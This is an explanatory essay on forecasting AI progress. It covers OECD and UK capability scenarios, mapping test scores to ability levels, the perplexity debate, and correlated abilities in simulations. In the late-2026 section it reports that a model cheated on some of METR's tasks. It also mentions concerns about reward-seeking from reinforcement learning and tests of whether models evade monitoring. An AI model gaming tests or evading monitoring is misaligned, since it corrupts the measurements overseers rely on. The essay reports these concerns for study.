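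Probabilities also require a complete list of outcomes, because they have to add up to 100%. Giving one future 30% leaves 70% for all the others, including those nobody has thought of. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed asking instead how surprised you would be by each outcome. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so you could be equally unsurprised by a plateau and a boom, and adding a third possibility wouldn't change your rating of either. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* recounts that planners at the oil company Shell noticed in the 1980s how close this was to their own method.

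Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the scenario method to Herman Kahn, who wrote out different paths to nuclear war for the US Air Force in the 1950s. Pierre Wack brought the method to Shell, which made it famous in business. He refused to attach probabilities because he thought managers already relied too heavily on statistical forecasts and would treat a scenario with a probability as another forecast. His successors added practical reasons. The least likely future is sometimes the most dangerous, and planning teams can usually agree that a future is plausible but rarely on how probable it is.

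### The OECD's four futures

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 apply this approach to the nine abilities. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research on AI progress and its inputs, and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the robot builder Hiroshi Ishiguro. They asked each specialist eight questions, such as what AI would do reliably by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, and what evidence there was for and against these predictions. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts.

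Each scenario has an explanation of how it could come about and a precedent from another technology. In Progress Stalls, existing methods reach their limits soon after 2025, much as airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots. In Progress Slows, researchers have already made the easy gains, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s. Progress Continues resembles Moore's law. Progress Accelerates resembles DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster as new methods arrived. In this scenario, part of the acceleration comes from AI systems that help develop AI. The precedents show that technologies have followed all four paths, but a probability would depend on how often each path occurs, which the precedents don't show.

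| Ability | Stalls (same as late 2024) | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

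Hobbs and colleagues call these levels hypothetical, and they did not use a formula to derive the table from their evidence. They also extrapolated task lengths for seven kinds of work, with doubling times that lengthen, stay constant or shorten depending on the scenario. However, those kinds of work don't correspond to the nine abilities.

The table still implies rates of progress. The average gain across the nine abilities between late 2024 and mid-2030 is 0.4 levels in Slows, 1.2 in Continues and 2.3 in Accelerates, or roughly 0.08, 0.2 and 0.4 levels a year. A forecaster who had to guess rates for a simulation can at least compare those guesses with these figures. The averages are rough because the levels are whole numbers.

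All four scenarios assume that the abilities keep their current rates of progress relative to one another. Nobody has measured those rates on the OECD's scales, so the assumption is also a judgement. The assumption is why the two physical abilities have the lowest level in every column, alone or tied.

To allow for other possibilities, Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario two variants:

- If progress stalls, AI could still improve at narrow problem solving (problem solving 3), or become a simple but dependable agent (metacognition 3).
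- If it slows, robots could do better than expected (both physical abilities 3), or AI could remain socially inept (social interaction 2).
- If it continues, AI could stay digital, with vision at 3 and both physical abilities at 2. Or it could be forgetful, unable to retain what it learns after training.
- If it accelerates, AI could reach level 5 in all nine abilities, or go beyond the scale in the seven that aren't physical.

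The forgetful variant is the most useful for someone building a simulation. The level for knowledge, learning and memory stays at 3, but social interaction drops to 2 and problem solving to 3, because both depend on remembering people and context. A program that draws nine separate rates would produce this profile only by coincidence.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider AI's future path too uncertain, and they find that the evidence can't rule out any of the scenarios or variants. They do report, in the fourth chapter but not the executive summary, that the experts expected performance in line with Slows and Continues. All of the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. For some, that range included superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

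### The UK's five

GO-Science's scenarios combine uncertainty about how capable AI becomes with five other uncertainties: who controls it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

For the first edition, written in 2023, GO-Science combined two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that contradicted themselves, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. Because the experts were choosing for contrast, the number of scenarios of one kind is not evidence of how likely that kind is. The 2026 edition keeps the method and rewrites the scenarios, and an annex sets out the three paths for AI capability that the scenarios share.

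| Path to 2030 | Mental work | Robots | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Beats experts where answers are easy to check, on tasks that take people days; weaker on open-ended work | Repetitive, precise jobs in controlled places | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches an average person at most tasks, including some that take a month or longer | Some jobs in real-world settings, rarely outside industry | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
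| Taken off | Beats experts at virtually everything, over any length of time | Complex jobs in changing settings, in many industries | Take-Off |

These closely match the OECD's upper three scenarios. The match is weak confirmation, because Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, advised GO-Science or reviewed its work. The UK set has no equivalent of Stalls. GO-Science says estimating likelihoods is outside the report's scope, but its first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", which amounts to a probability close to 100%.

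The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI capability but very different economies. In the first, firms use AI to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks, and unemployment is stable. In the second, firms replace staff, and unemployment rises to recession levels. This is a good argument for scenarios, because an employment minister with a perfect forecast of ability levels still wouldn't know whether unemployment will rise, which is the most important question.

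### Choosing a plan without probabilities

GO-Science advises officials to test a policy against every scenario, find out where it fails, and look for actions that help in several scenarios. This can settle a decision, as in an invented example where a government is considering a retraining programme for office workers. The table gives the total cost of each option in billions of pounds, including the cost of unemployment.

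| Option | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Small programme that can grow | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Full programme | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same scenario. If progress accelerates, having no programme costs 20 and the full programme costs 8, so the regret of having no programme is 12. The small programme's largest regret is only 4, the lowest of the three options, and the government can choose it without estimating how likely any scenario is.

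People who run simulations reply that the choice involves probabilities anyway. A government that picks the full programme to keep its expected costs down is acting as if Accelerates has a probability above 20%. Below that, the small programme is cheaper on average than the full one, whatever the probabilities of the other three scenarios.

The regret rule doesn't avoid the problem either. If the government adds the OECD's superintelligence variant, in which the three options cost 60, 40 and 15, the small programme's largest regret rises to 25 and the full programme becomes the best choice. Under this rule, listed scenarios have full influence and all others have none, so whoever writes the list is making a crude judgement of probability.

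When the UK's health department adapted GO-Science's scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department chose these three as the most relevant for testing its policies, which is a sensible reason, but in doing so it gave slow progress no weight.

Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, says that planners ought to treat scenarios equally but typically favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. In his experience, asking for probabilities makes them look at likely futures that they would prefer to ignore. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL warns that people who see an odd number of scenarios may assume the middle one is the most probable. This risk applies to GO-Science's three capability paths but not to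 the OECD's four scenarios.

Climate researchers have had the same argument for decades. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, held that a response to warming has to begin with how likely the warming is, and Rebonato (2024), in *Viewpoint*, argues that investors can't use climate scenarios that lack probabilities. A presentation by Preston (2014), however, quotes several researchers who consider it unwise or invalid to attach likelihoods to individual scenarios. It also describes a compromise from 2007, when Australia published climate projections with probabilities inside each emissions scenario but none for the scenarios themselves. The equivalent for AI would be a separate simulation for each of the OECD's four futures.

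Scenario writers can accept that every choice implies something about probability and still think that publishing a percentage does more harm than good. In the retraining example, officials who agree that Accelerates has a less than 20% chance can rule out the full programme on average cost without agreeing on an exact probability for any scenario. Some of the probabilities also depend on what the government does. GO-Science leaves UK policy out of its scenarios because they are meant to help choose that policy. A forecast of mass unemployment that already included the government's response would be of little use to the people deciding how to respond.

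Scenario writers have a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody can score their work. The OECD's scenarios run from a plateau to superintelligence, so almost any outcome in 2030 will fall among them. We know that experts underestimated AI at the mathematical olympiad only because they had written down a probability, 8.6%. Scenario writers respond that they aren't making predictions, and that a single outcome can't show a probability to be wrong either. The second point is true of one forecast, but a forecaster who makes 50 builds up a record that can be scored, which is impossible with unweighted scenarios.

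### What had happened by late 2026

The evidence behind the OECD's scenarios ends in October 2025. In the Stalls scenario, the time horizon for software levels off at about 4 hours, double its 2025 length, until 2030. METR had measured a longer horizon before the paper was published. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so the gain was mostly on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, the most METR could measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

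After that the measurements became hard to interpret. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

The best available figure for late 2026 is still Todd's indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours. The Slows scenario has a horizon of "2 days" in mid-2030, which means 48 hours of human work because the OECD uses 24-hour days. AI is therefore already most of the way to that horizon, with more than three years left. At the rate assumed in the Continues scenario, the horizon would be only 10 to 18 hours by now, depending on which of METR's measurements of GPT-5 is used as the starting point.

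The Continues scenario ends at a horizon of 24 of these long days, or about 14 working weeks. Reaching that from 35 hours by mid-2030 would require the horizon to double about every 10 or 11 months, which is slower than its average pace since 2019. Progress in software could therefore slow considerably and still match Continues, which assumes no slowdown. Naam's figures on how briefly AI agents can work unaided inside companies are a reason for caution about all these horizons, though they bear more on the horizon measure itself than on the OECD's use of it.

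One of the OECD's arguments against Accelerates was that shortages of computing power or new ideas could limit what AI contributes to its own development. Zvi reports that METR's November investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Other abilities have progressed unevenly. In Slows, AI reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science by mid-2030, but Claude Fable 5.2 had already solved two open problems in theoretical physics in November 2026, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The same model could control robots on tasks it had never trained for. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but a factory is a controlled setting,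 and robots in Slows work mostly in such settings. Software is ahead of Continues and robots may still be in Slows, so the closest match so far may be the variant in which AI stays digital.

The Stalls scenario, as the OECD described it, is no longer possible for software. AI could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a plateau after rapid progress to 2027 as one possibility. They gave the scenarios no probabilities, so readers have to judge for themselves how much the past year should change each scenario's likelihood, instead of working it out from a stated figure. The level tables are even harder to check without new ratings from the OECD, because whether AI's problem solving is now at level 3 or level 4 depends on how one translates test results into levels.

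## Can test scores be converted into ability levels?

Every measured rate of progress comes from tests, but the levels people care about are defined by descriptions. Level 5 for language on the OECD's scale, for instance, requires a system to handle humour and think critically, and no test score is defined as showing that. A simulation that forecasts levels from test results therefore needs a rule for converting scores into levels, and the choice of rule can move the forecast by years.

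### Scales that rank and scales with equal steps

Finishing places in a race show who was faster, but not by how much. The runner in second place may have finished one second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the third. Finishing times also show the gaps, because a second is the same length wherever it falls in the race. Statisticians call places an ordinal scale and times an interval scale. A rate such as "0.3 levels a year" makes sense only on an interval scale, since it assumes the levels are equally far apart.

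The OECD's levels are ordinal. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, they increase in difficulty and differ qualitatively from one another. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 5 may be further away for some abilities than for others.

The time a system takes to reach level 5 depends on the distance between levels, even if its starting point and speed stay the same. Suppose a system is at level 3.2 and each year covers 0.3 of the distance from level 3 to level 4. If the step from 4 to 5 is the same length, the system has 1.8 steps to go and reaches level 5 in 6 years. If that last step is twice as long, the remaining distance is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, which takes 9.3 years. If it is half as long, the remaining distance is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which takes 4.3 years.

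Test scores don't have equal steps either, as Todd noticed when he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small. The latent capability score is meant to correct this, but its steps are equal only if *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was right to use the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the results would still rank the models but would not determine the distances between them. The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady. Linear growth in the latent capability score corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and neither description is more correct.

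### Cut-points

A simulation can do without the assumption that levels are equally far apart. It tracks a continuous score *x* underneath, and gives each level a cut-point, the score at which a system first meets that level's description. If $c_2$ to $c_5$ are the cut-points for levels 2 to 5, then

$$\text{level} = 1 + \text{the number of cut-points } c_k \text{ with } c_k \le x$$

Converting test scores into ability levels requires choosing cut-points, much as examiners decide how many marks earn a B. But nobody knows where the cut-points for AI are, so the program draws them at random along with the rate of progress. Drawing the gaps between cut-points is safest, because positive gaps keep the cut-points in order.

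In the example above, let the step from level 3 to level 4 be one unit long. The forecaster thinks the last step is probably about as long, with an 80% chance that it is between half a unit and two units. For the rate, the program uses the same spread of 0.3 as for the doubling times earlier:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    rate      = 0.3 * exp(0.3 * standard_normal())    # units a year
    last_step = exp(0.54 * standard_normal())         # level 4 to level 5
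    years     = (0.8 + last_step) / rate
    store years
```

If only the rate is uncertain, the 80% interval for reaching level 5 is 4.1 to 8.8 years. If only the last step is uncertain, it is 4.3 to 9.3 years, and if both are, it is 3.7 to 10.8 years. Uncertainty about where level 5 begins therefore widens the interval about as much as uncertainty about the rate of progress.

Forecasters can estimate some cut-points from past ratings. The OECD's experts thought that language models had only just reached level 3 for language in November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1-mini scored about 135, so the cut-point for level 3 is probably near those scores, though this is a rough estimate because the index mixes many abilities. Putting the cut-point for level 4 at 150 would imply that GPT-5 reached that level in August 2025. The best score by August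 2026 was 161, so forecasters who think AI had still not reached level 4 by then must put the cut-point above 161.

There is no such evidence for the top levels. The OECD notes that the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but experts had to estimate performance at the higher ones. The most important cut-points in a long-range simulation are therefore based on expert opinion.

### When a test runs out

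Even a good test measures only part of the range of ability. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4o added only 2.3 points in 2024 and GPT-4.1 another 1.5 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

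A line fitted to the last three scores would suggest that progress had almost stopped, when in fact the test had no questions left that the models couldn't answer. A saturated test also can't show whether a system has passed the cut-points for higher levels. If level 4 requires more ability than the hardest question on a test, a perfect score shows only that a system has reached level 3.

### Rating the questions

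In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build scales with no upper limit. They started with the questions instead of the models, and wrote 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's minds. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the highest level described is "5 or above". In one classic puzzle, the reader has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

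GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. To measure one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues used only the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

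A model's ability level should stay the same if the test changes. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability level would still be 4.3. The level also doesn't depend on other models, whereas a latent capability score can shift when new models are added to the calculation. Measurements made years apart would therefore be comparable, which is necessary for calculating a rate of progress. The steps between levels may still be unequal, because the distance between levels 3 and 4, for example, depends on how the researchers wrote the descriptions.

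Among the 15 models in the study, larger ones knew more, and those that reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and, less predictably, understanding minds. The ratings predicted success on questions from unfamiliar benchmarks better than the usual methods did, which is some evidence that the scales measure real abilities.

Zhou and colleagues treat the length of a task as a separate source of difficulty. Getting ten additions right in a row is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical ability. METR's time horizon measures task length, although METR tries not to count a bundle of short tasks as a long one. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect fewer slips rather than a higher level of any particular ability.

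The ratings also showed that most benchmarks require no social understanding or spatial reasoning, so a model can score well on nearly everything without either. The first version of the scales covers only text. A later paper, *Scales++* (2025), used 16 of the scales to pick small sets of questions that can stand in for large benchmarks. This makes testing less expensive but doesn't add the missing evidence about social understanding and spatial reasoning.

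### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and gave each ability 10 points, so a score of 100 means an AI has met the definition.

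| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total's past growth is a poor basis for predicting when it will reach 100, because its components improve at different rates. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, or about 12 points a year. At that rate, the total would reach 100 in early 2029. But storing long-term memories scored zero both times, so at its measured rate it would never reach full marks. Mathematics has already reached its maximum and can't add any more points, however much the models improve.

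The total also depends on how one combines the parts. An average lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses an exponent *p* to control how far weak abilities pull the total down:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the 10 points for ability *i* that a model earns. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With *p* = 0.5, the scores in the table give about 15% for GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-5. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and both models score zero because of the missing memory. GPT-5's total is about twice GPT-4's with *p* = 1 and about three times with *p* = 0.5, so the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of *p*.

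Researchers also disagree about which abilities to include. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they think these human concepts reveal little about machines, while Hendrycks and colleagues give the two together a fifth of the points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, praises the ten-ability definition for fixing its list in advance, so that no system can pass by excelling at a convenient few. But it finds the definition unclear on whether good performance when prompted is enough.

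The ten separate scores are more useful for a simulation than the total. Each has a cut-point at 10 for "equal to a well-educated adult", which is a clearer target than most of the OECD's descriptions. But Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills, so their tests can't measure manipulation or robotic intelligence.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single score that needs no list of abilities. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and perplexity measures how badly it does so. To calculate it, one takes a text that the model hasn't seen and notes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is

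$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and lower is better. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and 0.76 to 47%.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports measurements on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. He argues that ordinary benchmarks stay useful for only a generation or two of models, while this measure has tracked progress throughout. He wants AI companies to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models.

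The apparent rate of progress depends heavily on the measure used. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

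The old rate seems far too slow for a period that included the first reasoning models. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is because perplexity (or "pretraining loss") measures a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code.

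His comparison, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and by the Chinese site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

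From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, while log-perplexity fell by 0.002, about one month of progress at the old rate. A limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to pursue reward. He would rather combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

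Pachocki had conceded much of this. He lists reasoning among the advances that perplexity misses, and says companies' figures are hard to compare because the companies use different data. Microsoft's AI chief also made the point about comparison, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki also warns that text is never completely predictable, so perplexity has a floor at some unknown value. Near that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so the scale doesn't have equal steps.

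Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He and Pachocki mainly disagree about how much a limit should depend on it. Kaplan's figures are a strong reason not to base simulated ability levels on perplexity alone. Perplexity also doesn't supply cut-points between levels. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70.

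### Tests and paid work

AI can now solve nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on this tier. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, does much worse at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. In its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result so far. A forecaster using FrontierMath would have concluded in September that AI equals a human professional, but one using the Remote Labor Index still would not.

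AI agents are improving at paid work, however. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In log-odds, which turn an S-shaped curve into a straight line, scores on the index have since risen about half as far as scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier did over a similar period. The comparison is rough because some tests have steeper curves than others, but it suggests that ability at paid work is lower than ability at mathematics and is rising more slowly.

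One reason for the gap is that a project requires many things at once. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, a system fails a task if any of its abilities falls short of what the task requires. Small failure rates also compound. If a project has ten essential parts and an agent gets each one right 91.5% of the time, it completes only 41% of projects.

Another reason is that researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR had pointed out between its tasks and real work. A program scores every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize a mistake. Witkin concludes that the time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, since models have improved at a similar pace on METR's messier tasks. Naam argues more narrowly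 that automatic marking selects for clear-cut problems, and the results from paid work support him.

A forecaster can allow for this in two ways. If the level describes professional work, the forecaster can base it on scores from paid projects, although these go back only about a year. Or the forecaster can keep the longer series of benchmark scores and raise the cut-point for "equal to a professional", with a wide range around it.

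### Which abilities a simulation can measure

The OECD says that language and vision have decades of benchmarks behind them, while social interaction and creativity lack formal tests. With the newer scales included, the position for the nine abilities is roughly this:

| Ability | Possible score underneath | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Latent capability score | No evidence for the cut-points of levels 4 and 5 |
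| Problem solving | Time horizon, or success at paid projects | Tests and paid work give different levels |
| Vision | Image benchmarks, or the visual score of Hendrycks and colleagues | The visual score has only two dated values |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Knowledge scales of Zhou and colleagues | Covers knowledge well, but not learning after training |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Three scales of Zhou and colleagues | Results only for models from before spring 2025 |
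| Social interaction | One scale of Zhou and colleagues | Most benchmarks don't test it |
| Manipulation | METR's simulated robotics horizon | Real objects may behave differently |
| Robotic intelligence | METR's simulated robotics horizon | Real surroundings may behave differently |
| Creativity | None | No score to which cut-points could apply |

For language and problem solving, the program can project a measured score forward and draw the cut-points between levels at random. Vision, knowledge and metacognition have usable scales, but someone would have to test old and new models on the same scale to get a reliable rate of progress. The two physical abilities depend on a proxy from simulated robots, so both the rate and the cut-points need a wide spread.

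Social understanding and creativity still depend on experts' estimates, because social understanding has a scale but too few test questions that require it, and creativity has no scale. The OECD planned to decide during 2026 which levels need new tests, and to start developing those tests in 2027. A rate of progress requires at least two rounds of results, so a measured rate for either ability is probably still years away.

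## Do different abilities advance together?

Besides a good rate of progress and good cut-points for all nine abilities, a simulation needs an estimate of how often the abilities advance quickly or slowly together. This estimate doesn't affect the forecast for any one ability, but it can determine the forecast for anything that needs several abilities at once, such as a teacher's job or an AI system that matches people at everything.

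### Nine even chances

Suppose each of the nine abilities has a 50% chance of passing some threshold by 2032. If the abilities are independent, the chance that all nine pass is 0.5 to the ninth power, or about 0.2%. If they always pass or fail together, the chance is 50%. The nine individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so you can't find out which answer is right by improving them.

Abilities are presumably partly correlated. One way to model this is to give each ability a hidden score from a bell curve centred on zero and count it as passing if the score is above zero. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all nine abilities pass is exactly 10%.

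One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is to draw a random number for each of the nine abilities from the same bell curve, then draw one more and subtract it from all nine. The extra number represents a shared obstacle, such as a chip shortage, and an ability passes if its own number is larger than the extra one. All nine pass only if the extra number is the smallest of the ten. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the smallest, which is why the chance that all nine pass is one in ten.

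By the same reasoning, the chance that no ability passes is also 10%, and every count from zero to nine is equally likely. If the abilities were independent, four or five would pass about half the time. The average count is 4.5 in both cases.

| Correlation between every pair | Two abilities both pass | Three all pass | Nine all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 17% | 2% |
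| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If each ability has a 50% chance of passing, correlation can at most double the chance that two abilities both pass. With nine abilities, a weak correlation of 0.2 multiplies the chance that all pass by twelve, and a strong correlation of 0.8 still leaves it below half of its maximum. Correlation lowers the chance of reaching a milestone that needs only one of the nine to pass, from 99.8% if they are independent to 90% at a correlation of 0.5 and 50% if they are perfectly correlated.

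Correlation matters less when one ability is far behind the others, because the chance of having all of them cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. If a job needs two abilities with an 80% chance each and a third with a 20% chance, the chance of having all three is 13% if they are independent and at most 20% otherwise. In such a case, a forecaster would do better to study the least likely ability than the correlation.

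### Building the correlation into the draws

The standard construction splits the luck in each ability's rate into a shared part and a part of its own:

$$z_i = \lambda_i F + \sqrt{1-\lambda_i^2}\;U_i, \qquad r_i = m_i\,e^{s_i z_i}$$

Here *F* is a draw from a standard bell curve that all abilities in a run share, and $U_i$ is a separate draw for ability *i*. The loading $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the ability depends on the shared factor. The second formula turns the hidden score into a rate of progress $r_i$ with median $m_i$ and spread $s_i$. Because of the square root, the loading doesn't change the forecast for any single ability. The correlation between two abilities' hidden scores is the product of their loadings, so a loading of 0.71 for every ability gives a correlation of 0.5 for every pair.

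The shared factor stands for whatever speeds up or slows down AI in general, including investment, chip supply and the help that AI gives to research. Suppose the seven cognitive abilities (counting vision and social interaction) have loadings of 0.9, while manipulation and robotic intelligence have loadings of 0.4. Two cognitive abilities then have a correlation of 0.81, and a cognitive and a physical one have 0.36. But the two physical abilities have a correlation of only 0.16 with each other, which is surely too low, since both depend on the same robots. A second factor that only they share can correct this:

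```
shared   = {cognitive: 0.9, physical: 0.4}
robotics = {cognitive: 0,   physical: 0.73}

repeat 10,000 times:
    F = standard_normal()        # drawn once per run, for all abilities
    G = standard_normal()        # drawn once per run, for physical ones
    for each ability:
        a, b = shared[kind], robotics[kind]
        own  = sqrt(1 - a*a - b*b) * standard_normal()
        rate = median_rate * exp(spread * (a*F + b*G + own))
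```

The correlation between the two physical abilities is now about 0.7. If every ability again has a 50% chance of passing, all seven cognitive abilities pass in 27% of runs, and all nine abilities pass in 15%.

These figures assume that only random variation in the rates decides whether an ability passes. The simulation also randomly draws the cut-points where levels begin, and uncertainty about them can matter as much as uncertainty about the rates. If the two matter equally and each ability's cut-point is independent of the others, a correlation of 0.8 between rates becomes 0.4 between outcomes, and the chance that all nine pass falls from 24% to 7%. If the OECD's experts may have been too strict, or too lenient, about every top level, the cut-points should share a common factor too.

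### The general factor in AI test results

The obvious source for the loadings is research on how AI test scores correlate, which uses a method from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this with a single factor, general intelligence. In people, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores.

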